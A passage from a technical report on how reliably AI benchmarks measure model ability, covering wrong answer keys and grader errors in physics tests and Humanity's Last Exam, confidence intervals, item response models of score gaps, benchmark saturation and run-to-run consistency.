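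| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 21 | unknown | 5 | 32.3 | 87.5 |

On the four benchmarks where the team reviewed only failures, 57% of the 250 cases were benchmark errors, 38% were grader errors and 5% were model errors.

Some of the errors are clear. One PHYBench question asks for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. The model answered P/(3√6) and the key was √6P/18, which is the same quantity, but the grading program gave no credit because it compared the form of the two expressions. In a Humanity's Last Exam question about the apparent angles between stars, the question writer had the right formula but made an arithmetic error at the end, so the key was −√2 instead of 2 − √2.

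Other errors come from missing information. A CritPt challenge asks for the lowest energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two common conventions applies, and the two give answers that differ by a factor of four. A physicist who knows the author's habits might guess the intended convention.

### Objections to the physics audit

The scores before and after correction come from different sets of questions. On four of the benchmarks, the team dropped the faulty questions, all of which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in the separate run. Dropping failed questions raises a score whether or not they are faulty. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the original score of 47.3% is about 95 right answers out of 202. If all of these were among the 116 questions the team kept, dropping the other 86 would by itself raise the score to 82%. The corrected score was 79%, so the increase is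 no evidence, beyond the reviewers' judgement, that the dropped questions were faulty.

The same argument fails for PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. Dropping the 13 faulty PHYBench questions could raise the score from 26.5% to about 30%, far below the 90% reached after correction. Nearly all of the increase to 90% came from accepting correct answers that the original grading program had rejected.

Reviewing only failed questions also misses any wrong key that the model happened to match. These questions stay in the corrected set and count as successes, so the corrected scores may be somewhat too high. CMT-Benchmark gives an idea of how often a model gets credit on faulty questions. Before the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 30 answers marked correct, but only 20 of the 50 questions were sound, so at least 10 of those answers were to faulty questions. Presumably the model guessed what the author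 meant.

The reviewers didn't always agree. Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 failures independently, and their verdicts differed on 56, which a third reviewer then settled. In 34 of those cases the dispute was over whether to blame the benchmark or the grader, and either verdict clears the model. The other 22 concerned whether the model was at fault. Even if all of them had gone against it, model errors would make up at most 34 of the 250 cases, or 14%. (The reviewers also saw a preliminary review written by an AI system, and it isn't clear how much that influenced them.)

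### What changed on CritPt

CritPt has the largest score increase among the expert-written benchmarks, and most of it came before anyone repaired a question. The official answers are not public, so the physicists worked out their own answers to 56 of the 70 challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% against these answers on the original wording. After the team repaired 19 challenges and dropped two, the score rose to 87.5%.

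The choice of the 56 challenges can't explain the difference from the earlier 32.3%, which Artificial Analysis measured on all 70. Even if the model had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66% overall. GPT-5.6 Sol also had tools in the audit, which may have helped, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had none and still rose from 17.7% to 54.6% after the repairs.

Different answer keys and grading therefore probably account for most of the rise, but nobody outside the CritPt team can say which of the two matters more. Some of the new answers may also be wrong. A single physicist handled each challenge and could use AI tools, so a mistake that models commonly make might have entered the new key. According to Sous and colleagues, Anthropic separately had experts correct 31 of the problem statements, and its Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected version. The model and grader were different, but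 this result makes it less likely that the high scores are peculiar to one group of reviewers.

So the original CritPt scores were a poor guide to how well models solve problems of this kind. But corrected scores near 90% don't show that the models can do physics research. The same team used agents built on GPT models to attempt several open problems in theoretical physics and did not fully solve any of them.

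### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Every question in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark made by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, passed a failure filter before experts reviewed it. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question and about 13,000 questions that stumped the models and went on to reviewers. If each attempt was a separate question, f was about 0.19. In that case, if just 5% of the submissions had wrong keys, those could have made up 27% of the questions that reached the reviewers. Contributors could revise a question and try again, so the real f may have been higher and the share of wrong keys lower.

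The makers also offered $500,000 in prizes, and contributors first had to write a question that models got wrong. An easy question with a wrong answer key could meet this requirement, because a model that answered correctly would be marked wrong. Reviewers were the main safeguard, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

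FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI systems for scientific research, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions in July 2025. Using AI-based literature searches and human review, it found that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers, with a margin of error of about 4 points. In their own later check of questions in these fields, the makers estimated that experts disagreed with 18% of the answers, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count. Much of the difference between the two audits may therefore come from how much disagreement each required. The makers have since started a version that they update as people report errors, and in 2026 they released HLE-Diamond, the refined set of 1,000 questions.

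*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts first judged each question and answer, several models attempted it eight times, and a second group of experts made the final decision. This left 668 questions unchanged. For those that seemed repairable, two teams of experts each proposed a correction and a final reviewer chose one or combined them, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are labelled "uncertain" because the reviewers couldn't determine whether they were valid.

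The number of revised questions overstates the errors that affect scores, since some revisions changed only the written explanation. The score gains give a better estimate. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the text questions whose wording or answer had changed and 9.9 points on all the text questions. If its score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up about 26% of the text questions. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 also imply about 26%.

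Most of the faulty answers were wrong rather than incomplete or badly formatted, including 97% of the answer errors in biology and medicine. One question described a patient with a complete palsy of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The original key put the damage in the reticular formation, but the correct location is the midbrain. Errors like this in the test could lead a doctor who sees a low score on this part to conclude that the model lacks basic anatomy.

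The repaired questions were easier for models than the rest of the test. Grok 4.1 scored 43% on them and, by the same arithmetic, about 24% on the others. For GPT-5.2 the scores were 52% and 40%. A failure filter would be expected to produce this gap, since a question with a wrong key can pass it without being hard. But the experts also saw model answers while making their repairs, and this may have biased them towards those answers, which would also raise the scores.

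The two audits that cover the physics questions are hard to reconcile in detail. Sous and colleagues blamed the benchmark for 86 of the 202 text questions, or 43%, without checking the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol got right. Zhai and colleagues repaired few physics questions and left most of the doubtful ones as uncertain. Perhaps many of these questions can be read in more than one way. A physicist can reasonably call that a fault but can't correct it without asking whoever wrote the question.

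### Checks before release

The easiest way to find wrong answer keys is to recheck the items that nearly every model fails. In *Beyond Accuracy*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) took 73 multiple-choice questions from statistics exams and compared the key with the original exam materials whenever at most one of 15 models had answered correctly. Two keys were wrong, both in the same high-school exam. The other questions they checked were hard, depended on an image, or referred to the result of an earlier question that the models hadn't seen. Questions of this last kind have correct keys, but a benchmark designer would want to drop them too.

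Items deserve the closest look when several strong models agree on an answer other than the key, or when a model scores far below chance on questions with two options. GPT-5.2, for example, mostly answered a set of housing-law questions in DeonticBench the opposite way from the key. Low confidence is a weaker sign of a faulty question. In HLE-Verified, models' stated confidence rose by about 2 to 11 points after experts repaired one. Models can share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove the key wrong, and Zhai and colleagues therefore left the final decision to experts.

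Experts find more errors if they answer each question before seeing the key, as the second experts did for Yandex's medical and legal tests. This takes time, but less for a hard subset, which is often only a small part of the full set.

Questions that pass a check by models still need human review. For *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) generated Korean exam questions and kept those that passed an AI review on eleven criteria and that a weak model got wrong. Human reviewers then read 301 of these and sent back 49, or 16%. They sent questions back for any defect in the wording, the options or the knowledge required, so the share with wrong answer keys was lower.

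If there are too many items to check, designers can check a random sample from the hard subset and publish the result. If 20 items in a sample of 100 are faulty, the true share in the subset is probably between 13% and 29%. Designers should also sample the items outside the subset. Otherwise they can't tell whether the filter raised the error rate, and they will miss the wrong keys that models happen to match. Guo also suggests running the same filter on a fully relabelled set to see what share of errors it lets through, but this is only possible if the designer's field has such a set.

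Grading programs need to be tested too. A designer can give the program answers known to be right, written in different forms, and count how many it rejects. On PHYBench, testing the grader on a few algebraically equivalent versions of each key would have exposed the problem before any model took the test.

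## Measuring a gap and comparing it between models and over time

Checking the answer keys makes a hard subset more trustworthy but not larger, and many hard subsets have only a few dozen items. Suppose a model gets 20 of 40 hard items right. The usual standard error of an accuracy A measured on n items is

SE = √(A(1 − A) / n)

which is √(0.25/40) here, or 7.9 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the score is 50% plus or minus about 15 points. With 1,000 items, the margin would be 3 points. The very wide intervals on DeonticBench's hard tax calculations come from this formula's small n.

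*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar items. The confidence interval shows how far the score may be from the model's accuracy on the whole pool. For a hard subset, the pool is every item the designers might have written that would have passed the same selection. The interval does not account for errors in the selection, such as items included because a model missed them by chance in the filtering run.

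Miller recommends this formula for any test with a large number of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and most of DeonticBench's and CritPt's subsets are that small. In their simulations with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula also works poorly when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. For a model that answers 38 of 40 questions correctly, it gives an interval that extends to 101.8%, and for one that answers none correctly, it gives 0% with no margin of error. The Wilson interval, one of the two alternatives they recommend, runs from 83.5% to 98.6% in the first case and from 0% to 8.8% in the second. At 50% accuracy, the two methods give nearly the same interval.

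Related questions increase the uncertainty further. Miller's example is a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to miss several of its questions, so the test provides less independent information than 9,622 unrelated questions would. The simple formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points, and a version that accounts for the grouping gave 1.34. CritPt's checkpoints need the same correction because each physics problem has several of them.

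### Why repeated runs don't remove the uncertainty

Running the model several times on each item removes only the part of the error that comes from variation in its answers. Let σ² again be the variance of the model's chance of success from item to item, and let v be the average variance of its result on a single item. With K runs per item,

SE² = (σ² + v/K) / n

More runs shrink the second term but not the first, which comes from sampling the items. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chances of success on different items are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so σ² is 1/12 and v is 1/6. For 40 such items, the margin is 15 points with one run, 11 with four and 10 with ten, and it never falls below 9 however many runs are added. If the model always gives the same answer to the same item, v is zero and extra runs don't reduce the margin.

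For a test of 198 questions, Miller calculates the smallest difference between two models that an evaluator would detect 80% of the time. Running the test ten times instead of once reduces this difference from 13.2 points to 7.5, but by the same formula, more runs could never reduce it below 6.6. A test needs about 970 questions to detect a 3-point difference, even if the models' answers don't vary between runs.

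Evaluators can also make answers more uniform by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, but Miller advises against doing this to reduce noise. The model may then always get a question right that it used to get right 60% of the time, and always miss one that it used to get right 40% of the time. This removes the variation between runs but increases the variation between questions.

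### Comparing with the remainder

The full-set score and the hard score both include the hard items, so an interval for the accuracy gap can't treat them as independent measurements. The hard subset and the remainder have no items in common, so the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(SE_rest² + SE_hard²). Multiplying that difference and its margin of error by 1 − w, where w is the hard subset's share of the full set, gives the accuracy gap and its margin.

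If a model scores 50% on a test's 200 hard items and 80% on the other 200, the difference is 30 points, plus or minus 9. The accuracy gap between the full-set score of 65% and the hard score is 15 points, plus or minus 4.4. Treating the full-set and hard scores as independent would give a margin of 8.4 points, nearly twice as wide as it should be.

If the test has 40 hard items and 360 others, and the two scores stay the same, the difference is 30 points plus or minus 16. Nearly all of that margin comes from the 40 hard items, so adding a thousand easy items would barely reduce it.

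### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose model A gets 24 of 40 hard items right and model B gets 16. If we treat the scores as independent, A's lead is 20 points plus or minus 21, which could easily be chance. But both models answered the same items, and the 30 or so on which they had the same result are no help in deciding which is better. A paired test therefore uses only the items on which their results differ.

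Suppose model A answers 24 items correctly and model B answers 16 of the same items correctly. If A alone was right on 9 items and B alone on 1, A's lead is convincing, because two equally good models would split ten disagreements at least that unevenly only about 2% of the time. If A alone was right on 16 and B alone on 8, the scores are the same, but equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. Readers can't tell from the two published scores whether the lead is real. They need each model's result on every item, or at least the number of items that each model alone got right.

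Miller recommends paired comparisons wherever possible, because models tend to find the same questions hard and the shared difficulty cancels out. To compare the gaps of models A and B this way, the evaluator subtracts B's result from A's on each item, averages these differences over the remainder and over the hard subset, and subtracts one average from the other. Comparing gaps is less precise than comparing hard scores alone, because it adds the error from the remainder. Even in the more favourable version of the example above, the 40 hard items contribute a margin of error of about 14 points.

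### Why the gap rises and then falls

A precisely measured gap is still hard to compare between models, because its size depends on how good each model is overall. This happens in the Rasch model, which Kordi and colleagues used to rank questions, because a language model's chance of answering a question correctly depends only on θ − β, its ability minus the question's difficulty.

Suppose all the items in the remainder are equally difficult and the hard items are all d units harder. Let t be the model's ability measured from the point midway between the two difficulties. Then

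A_rest − A_hard = 1/(1 + e^−(t + d/2)) − 1/(1 + e^−(t − d/2))

which simplifies to

A_rest − A_hard = sinh(d/2) / (cosh t + cosh(d/2))

Here sinh x is (e^x − e^−x)/2 and cosh x is (e^x + e^−x)/2. Only cosh t depends on the model's ability. It is smallest at t = 0, where it equals 1, and it grows in both directions. The difference is therefore largest for a model whose ability is midway between the two difficulties, where the expression reduces to tanh(d/4). The table gives values for d = 2.

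| Ability relative to the midpoint | Remainder (%) | Hard subset (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 11.9 | 1.8 | 10.1 |
| −1 | 50.0 | 11.9 | 38.1 |
| 0 | 73.1 | 26.9 | 46.2 |
| 1 | 88.1 | 50.0 | 38.1 |
| 3 | 98.2 | 88.1 | 10.1 |

The hard items are equally hard in every row. The models in the first and last rows have the same 10-point difference, although one fails nearly everything and the other gets 88% of the hard items right. As a developer's models improve from the first row to the third, the difference more than quadruples, and a reader who took it as a sign of unreliability would conclude that the models were getting worse. (The accuracy gap follows the same curve, multiplied by 1 − w.)

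A large difference sets a minimum on how much harder the hard items are. A difference of 46 points requires d to be at least 2, whatever the model's ability. A very weak or very strong model can produce a small difference at any value of d, so a small difference sets no maximum.

Real questions within each group also vary in difficulty, which usually lowers the peak and spreads it over a wider range of abilities. *Domain-specific ECI*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, allows for this when it models scores on whole benchmarks. It fits a similar logistic curve but gives each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty. The slope reflects how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. If a hard subset and its remainder have different slopes, no single d describes the distance between them.

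### Log-odds and the guessing floor

The log-odds of an accuracy A are ln(A/(1 − A)). In the Rasch model they equal θ − β, so subtracting the hard subset's log-odds from the remainder's gives d, whatever the model's ability. This difference is 2 in every row of the table.

How quickly a gap appears to narrow can depend on the scale used to measure it. On HealthBench, the unadjusted score on the hard conversations was 42 points below the score on the rest for o1, 35 for o3 and 28 for GPT-6 Astra. The gap therefore narrowed by 7 points at each step. In log-odds, it fell from 2.5 to 1.5 and then to 1.2, so about three-quarters of the narrowing came between o1 and o3. The log-odds figures are rough because HealthBench gives partial credit and has a noise ceiling.

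Multiple-choice tests need a further correction. The guessing floor, the score that random answering would reach, is 25% with four options. If a model knows the answer with probability P and otherwise guesses with success rate c, its accuracy is

A = c + (1 − c)P

Guessing on multiple-choice questions multiplies every difference between easy and hard items by 1 − c, where c is the chance of guessing correctly. With four options, the 46-point peak in the table becomes 35 points, and very weak models have almost no gap because they score near 25% on both groups. Converting each group's accuracy A to P = (A − c)/(1 − c), the estimated share of answers known, corrects for guessing before the groups are compared. For example, GPT-4's 39% on GPQA Diamond in 2023 corresponds to knowing about 19% of the answers and guessing the rest.

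Correcting for guessing also magnifies noise. A score of 31% on 198 four-option questions has a margin of about 6 points. The corrected score is 8%, with a margin of about 9 points, so its log-odds could be almost anything below −1.6. Wrong answer keys cause a similar problem near 100%, because they cap the score of a model that answers everything correctly. Log-odds are therefore most useful in the middle of the scale.

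### GPQA Diamond, 2023 to 2026

The top scores on GPQA Diamond have risen from near the floor to near the ceiling in about three years. The first four scores in the next table come from a collection of Epoch AI's own test runs, and each was the highest in that collection when the model came out. The fifth comes from Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, and the last from Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*.

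| Model | Release | Score (%) | Corrected for guessing (%) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 31 | 8 | −2.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 47 | 29 | −0.9 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 77 | 69 | 0.8 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 87 | 83 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 95 | 94 | 2.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | by September 2026 | 96 | 95 | 3.0 |

(Epoch's 31% for GPT-4 is lower than the 39% in the original GPQA paper, which used worked examples in the prompt.)

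The best score rose fastest in the middle of the scale, as expected from the logistic curve. It gained about 3 points a month between Claude 3 Opus and o1, but only about 1 a month between Grok 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In log-odds it rose more steadily, by 0.11 to 0.18 a month at every step up to Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the first step depends on GPT-4's very uncertain starting value. The 9-point gain from Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra equals 1.4 in log-odds, nearly as much as the 30-point gain from Claude 3 Opus to o1.

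Near the top of the GPQA Diamond rankings, one or two questions can change a model's rank. A score of 96.3% means about seven wrong answers out of 198, and the first and third models on Vals AI's list are less than two questions apart. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from its Intelligence Index on 4 September 2026 because it considered the benchmark saturated. Vals AI has also stopped running it on new models.

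We can't tell from these scores whether Diamond's accuracy gap rose and then fell, because Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis don't list scores for the other GPQA questions. But GPT-4 had almost no gap in 2023, when it scored about the same on all three GPQA sets. A model that scores 96.3% on Diamond also has a small gap, at most 3.7 points, because no score can exceed 100%.

### Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath

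The rise and fall does appear when we compare GPQA Diamond with Humanity's Last Exam. The item response model applies to any two groups of items, although the difference between scores on two separate tests is not an accuracy gap. The guessing floor on Humanity's Last Exam is also low, at about 4%. According to Epoch AI, about 80% of its questions require an exact answer and most of the others have at least five options.

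In early 2025 the best models scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, while the best score in the paper that introduced Humanity's Last Exam was 8%, a difference of 69 points. GPT-4's difference in 2023 would have been at most 31 points, because it scored only 31% on GPQA Diamond. In 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the top score on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, 55.5%, which was 41 points below the best GPQA Diamond score that Artificial Analysis reported. In November Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, which reduces the difference to about 22 points.

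The simple model therefore gets the shape right, but scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose faster than it predicts. If the log-odds distance had stayed at its early 2025 value, a model with 96% on GPQA Diamond would score between 30% and 43% on Humanity's Last Exam, depending on how much of the original 8% was guessing. The actual score of 55.5% is well above this range. One likely reason is that the question filter used some of the same early models, which would have lowered their scores on the finished test. Developers may also have worked harder on the newer test once the older one was nearly solved.

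The scores in this history come from different set-ups. The 8% and 74.2% are for the full test, whereas the 55.5% excludes questions with images. Tools such as web search and code execution also add several points. Claude Mythos Preview scores 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to notes titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. Refusals were also handled differently. Claude Fable 5 scored 53% despite refusing 9% of the questions, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, while the 55.5% includes Claude Opus 4.8's answers to questions that Fable 5 refused. The rise from 8% to 74.2% therefore overstates how much the models improved without tools, though tools probably account for only a small part of the rise.

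On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems, the gap between easier and harder problems disappeared before accuracy on either group reached 100%. The set has four difficulty tiers, and Epoch AI originally found that models solved more problems in the lower ones. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on tier 4, the hardest. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Fable 5 scores 87% on tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on a revised tier 4. With 87% on the lower tiers, a fixed d of 2 would still produce a gap of about 40 points. Either the tiers no longer match what is hard for this model, or the revision made tier 4 easier to score well on, as corrected answer keys did for CritPt.

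### Where Humanity's Last Exam measures most precisely

Besides explaining gaps, an item response model can show which models a test can distinguish. Stanford researchers Sharma, Nadela and Matteson used one this way for part of Humanity's Last Exam in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*. They ran 37 models on the exam's 513 multiple-choice questions without images and kept the 29 models with nearly complete results. They then dropped 85 questions that all 29 models got wrong, which left 428.

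They used a model that gives each item a discrimination a as well as a difficulty. An item with high discrimination separates models just above its difficulty from those just below it. The information that the whole test provides about a model of ability θ is

I(θ) = Σ a²P(1 − P)

where P is the model's chance of getting each item right, and the sum runs over all items. The product P(1 − P) is 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.02 when P is 98%, so an item reveals most about models that get it right about half the time. The same product explains the rise and fall of the gap, since for small d the difference between two groups of items is roughly d times P(1 − P).

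The benchmark's information peaked at an ability of −0.35, within the range of most of the 29 models, and was substantially lower at abilities above zero, where the strongest models were. Engineering questions had the highest share of their information in that upper range, 69%, but they make up only 4% of the benchmark. A test that only experts can answer may therefore separate average models better than it separates the best ones.

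Leaving out 85 questions weakens this finding. Questions that every model fails can't distinguish between the 29 models, but some might distinguish between stronger ones, and others may have wrong answer keys. Sharma and colleagues also estimated two numbers for each of 428 questions from only 29 answers, one per model, and their formula doesn't account for correct guesses, although every question was multiple-choice. The finding is plausible for this group of models but provides little evidence about the exact-answer questions that make up most of the test.

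Sharma and colleagues also conclude that the questions measure a single general ability, not separate abilities in mathematics, medicine and so on. Their main statistic for this is 0.998 out of 1, but it approaches 1 for almost any long test whose items have a modest amount in common. The correlations between ability in one subject and overall ability are more informative. They range from 0.81 to 0.87 in the four subjects with enough questions, which suggests that one number describes a model fairly well, although its ability may still differ somewhat between fields.

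Evaluators can also use item response models to pick informative items for a shorter test, but accuracy on those items may differ from accuracy on the full set. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages* (2026) found that one selection overestimated full accuracy on MMLU by about 8 points, while another underestimated it by about 6. Evaluators who use such a subset should compare estimated abilities or adjust the raw score for the difficulty of the chosen items.

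### What predicts saturation

A saturated benchmark can't have much of a gap, so it would be useful to know which benchmarks will saturate. Akhtar and colleagues recorded 14 properties of each of their 60 benchmarks and tested which were associated with a high saturation index. In a regression on several properties, age and the number of test items had the most consistent effects. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This trend with age was not statistically significant on its own.

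Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Open-ended benchmarks were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones, and benchmarks with private test questions were about as saturated as public ones, though the second comparison is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Artificial Analysis has doubled the weight of private material in its index to 40%, for the separate reason that developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen.

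In Akhtar and colleagues' study, expert-written benchmarks seemed to take longer to saturate than crowdsourced ones of similar age. However, one of their examples is BIG-Bench Hard, which they class as unsaturated even though the best scores on it had passed 90% by early 2025. An old benchmark can seem to still separate the best models if few developers update its public leaderboard.

The index also depends on how test size is weighted. By default, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of items, so the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond count as 14. For the first and third scores on Vals AI's list, their formula then gives an index of 0.99, compared with 0.89 when all 198 questions are counted. GPQA Diamond is highly saturated either way. But when Akhtar and colleagues counted every item, only 18% of the 60 benchmarks remained in the same one of five saturation categories, although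 the ranking from least to most saturated changed little.

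## What reliability means and which part of it the gap measures

Even a precisely measured gap covers only part of reliability, which has at least four meanings. The first is average accuracy, the share of attempts a model gets right. The second is consistency, which means getting the same item right on every repeated attempt, or across small variations of it. The third is good calibration, which means that the model's stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. The fourth is predictable failure, which means that the model fails where a user expects it to, so the user knows which answers to check.

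Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, draw a similar list from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. They add the severity of failures, because an accuracy score treats a formatting slip and a deleted database alike. They use "predictability" to mean that an AI agent's own confidence shows when it is likely to fail, which this report calls calibration. Calibration is different from a user's expectations, because people usually decide what to ask a model before they see how confident it is.

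### Two models with 80% accuracy

Suppose a patchy model always gets the same 80% of a test's items right and always fails the other 20%, while an erratic model has an 80% chance of getting each item right. Suppose also that the hard subset consists of exactly the items the patchy model fails. The table shows what each model would score in new runs, in percent, and the gap in points.

| | Patchy model | Erratic model |
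|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80 | 80 |
| Items right on all five of five attempts | 80 | 33 |
| Items right on at least three of five attempts | 80 | 94 |
| Items right on at least one of five attempts | 80 | over 99.9 |
| Accuracy gap | 80 | 0 |

Anyone who judges reliability by the size of the gap would prefer the erratic model, although it gets only a third of the items right in all five attempts. The patchy model is clearly better for a user who can recognise the items it fails, because that user can give those items to a person and rely on the model for the rest. A user who can't recognise them gets one wrong answer in five from either model. For that user, asking five times and taking the majority answer raises the erratic model's accuracy to 94% but doesn't improve the patchy model's.

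These gaps hold only for new runs. If a model's stored answers were used to select its hard subset, scoring those same answers would give either model an 80-point gap.

Calibration doesn't distinguish the two models either. If each states 80% confidence in every answer, both are perfectly calibrated. The patchy model would also be perfectly calibrated, and much more useful, if it stated 100% confidence on the items it gets right and 0% on the others.

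### Variation between items and within items

Let p be a model's chance of success on a given item. As before, μ is the average of p, σ² is its variance from item to item, and v is the average variance of a single result, which is p(1 − p) for each item. Together, σ² and v make up a total that depends only on average accuracy:

μ(1 − μ) = σ² + v

This follows because the average of p − p² is μ minus the average of p², and the average of p² is μ² + σ². *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the two parts data variance and prediction variance. The total is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both imaginary models, all of it between items for the patchy model and within items for the erratic one.

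An accuracy gap can come only from σ². Write G for the gap as a fraction and w for the hard subset's share of the items. The part of σ² that lies between the hard subset and the remainder is w(1 − w)(A_rest − A_hard)², which equals wG²/(1 − w). Since this part can't exceed the whole of σ²,

G ≤ σ √((1 − w)/w)

For the patchy model, σ is 0.4 and w is 0.2, so the largest possible gap is 0.4 × 2, or 80 points. The model reaches this maximum because the hard subset consists of exactly the questions it fails. For the erratic model, σ is zero, so no hard subset would produce a gap in new runs, except by chance.

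The gap is much less informative about consistency. The model in this reference's first example scores 70% on the full set, 80% on the remainder and 30% on the hard fifth of the items. Its total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the 40-point gap accounts for 0.04 of that. The other 0.17 could come from variation within items or between items in the same group.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering each hard item correctly and an 80% chance on every other item. Over five runs, it would get 26% of all items right every time. A model that always gives the same answer to each item would get 70% right every time. Both models would score 70% on the full benchmark and 30% on the hard subset, so only repeated runs can distinguish them.

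A gap of zero is just as ambiguous. Suppose the designers chose the hard subset by human ratings, and the patchy model fails at the same rate on that subset as on the remainder. The model then has no gap, even though its failures are as concentrated as before. The gap therefore measures how unevenly failures are split between the designers' hard subset and the remainder.

At least one medical study has found concentrated failures. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found near-perfect accuracy overall, but different model families made identical errors on the hardest items. The errors clustered in questions that require Bayesian probability or involve evolving scientific knowledge. A genetics department could learn to check answers to these kinds of questions, although an outdated answer key might explain some of the shared errors in fast-moving areas.

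A model that always gives the right answer to an item fails it on every run if the answer key is wrong, so wrong keys add to σ² and can widen the gap without adding to v. Results from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, are consistent with this. Earlier reviewers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26, accuracy and calibration improved, but consistency didn't reliably change.

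### Measurements of consistency

Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over tasks, which equals 1 − 4v. The patchy model scores 1 and the erratic model 0.36. A model that failed every task every time would also score 1, so the measure makes sense only alongside accuracy.

The study covers 15 models dating from early 2024 to mid-2026. Each was run five times on every task of τ-bench and of GAIA, a test of general assistants that browse the web and handle files. Consistency was low even for the newest models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Calibration improved noticeably over those two years, but consistency improved little. The study used only two benchmarks, with one agent set-up for each.

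In most cases, consistency rose or fell steadily across GAIA's three difficulty levels, from easiest to hardest. Either trend is compatible with the formula for variation, p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50%. A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 60% becomes less consistent on harder tasks, while one whose accuracy falls from 40% to 10% becomes more consistent. An accuracy gap between easy and hard tasks can therefore occur whether consistency rises or falls.

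Models can vary between runs by more than a few answers. *Beyond accuracy: evaluating the reliability of large language models for medical assessment* ran twelve models three times each on tasks in medical education. Several made no errors when they completed the work but failed completely on at least one run, so a single run could have placed them among the best.

Small changes in wording reveal more variation. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) adds subtly different versions of each prompt to IFEval, a test of whether models follow precise instructions. GPT-5 was the most reliable model, but its score still fell by 18.3% in relative terms when it had to get every version right. A small Qwen3 model had the largest drop, 61.8%. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that larger Qwen3 models and models that reasoned at length were also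 more consistent when questions were paraphrased, though many answers still changed. These results seem to conflict with Rabanser and colleagues' finding about small models, but an agent that acts over many steps has more ways to vary than a model that answers one question.

Studies of wording often can't separate its effect from chance variation between runs. *Brittlebench* (2026) splits variance as above but runs each version of an item only once, so its within-item variance combines the effect of wording with any variation between runs.

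Wording also affects which items look hard. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested models on easy science questions under 32 combinations of wording, option order and number of worked examples. An item's difficulty for a model, when measured with only one combination, had a reliability of at most 0.65, where 1 would mean no measurement noise.

### Humanity's First Exam

The 544 easy prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* also test consistency. Kelly and colleagues at Google arranged them in 136 families of four, each with an original prompt and three variants that need the same skill but change the names, order or layout. The team ran each of 18 models six times on every prompt. From these runs they estimated how often a model that tried each prompt in a family four times would get all 16 attempts right.

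The table gives percentages for six of the models. The last column is calculated from the first and shows how often a model would succeed 16 times if it had the same chance of success on every attempt, like the erratic model above.

| Model | One attempt | Four attempts at a prompt, all right | 16 attempts across a family, all right | Same, if every attempt had equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 | 70 |
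| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 | 23 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 60.9 | 25.6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 52.6 | 18.6 | 0.2 |

(The benchmark counts refusals as failures. If refusals and other missing answers counted as successes, Opus 5.5 would reach 67.4% on whole families.)

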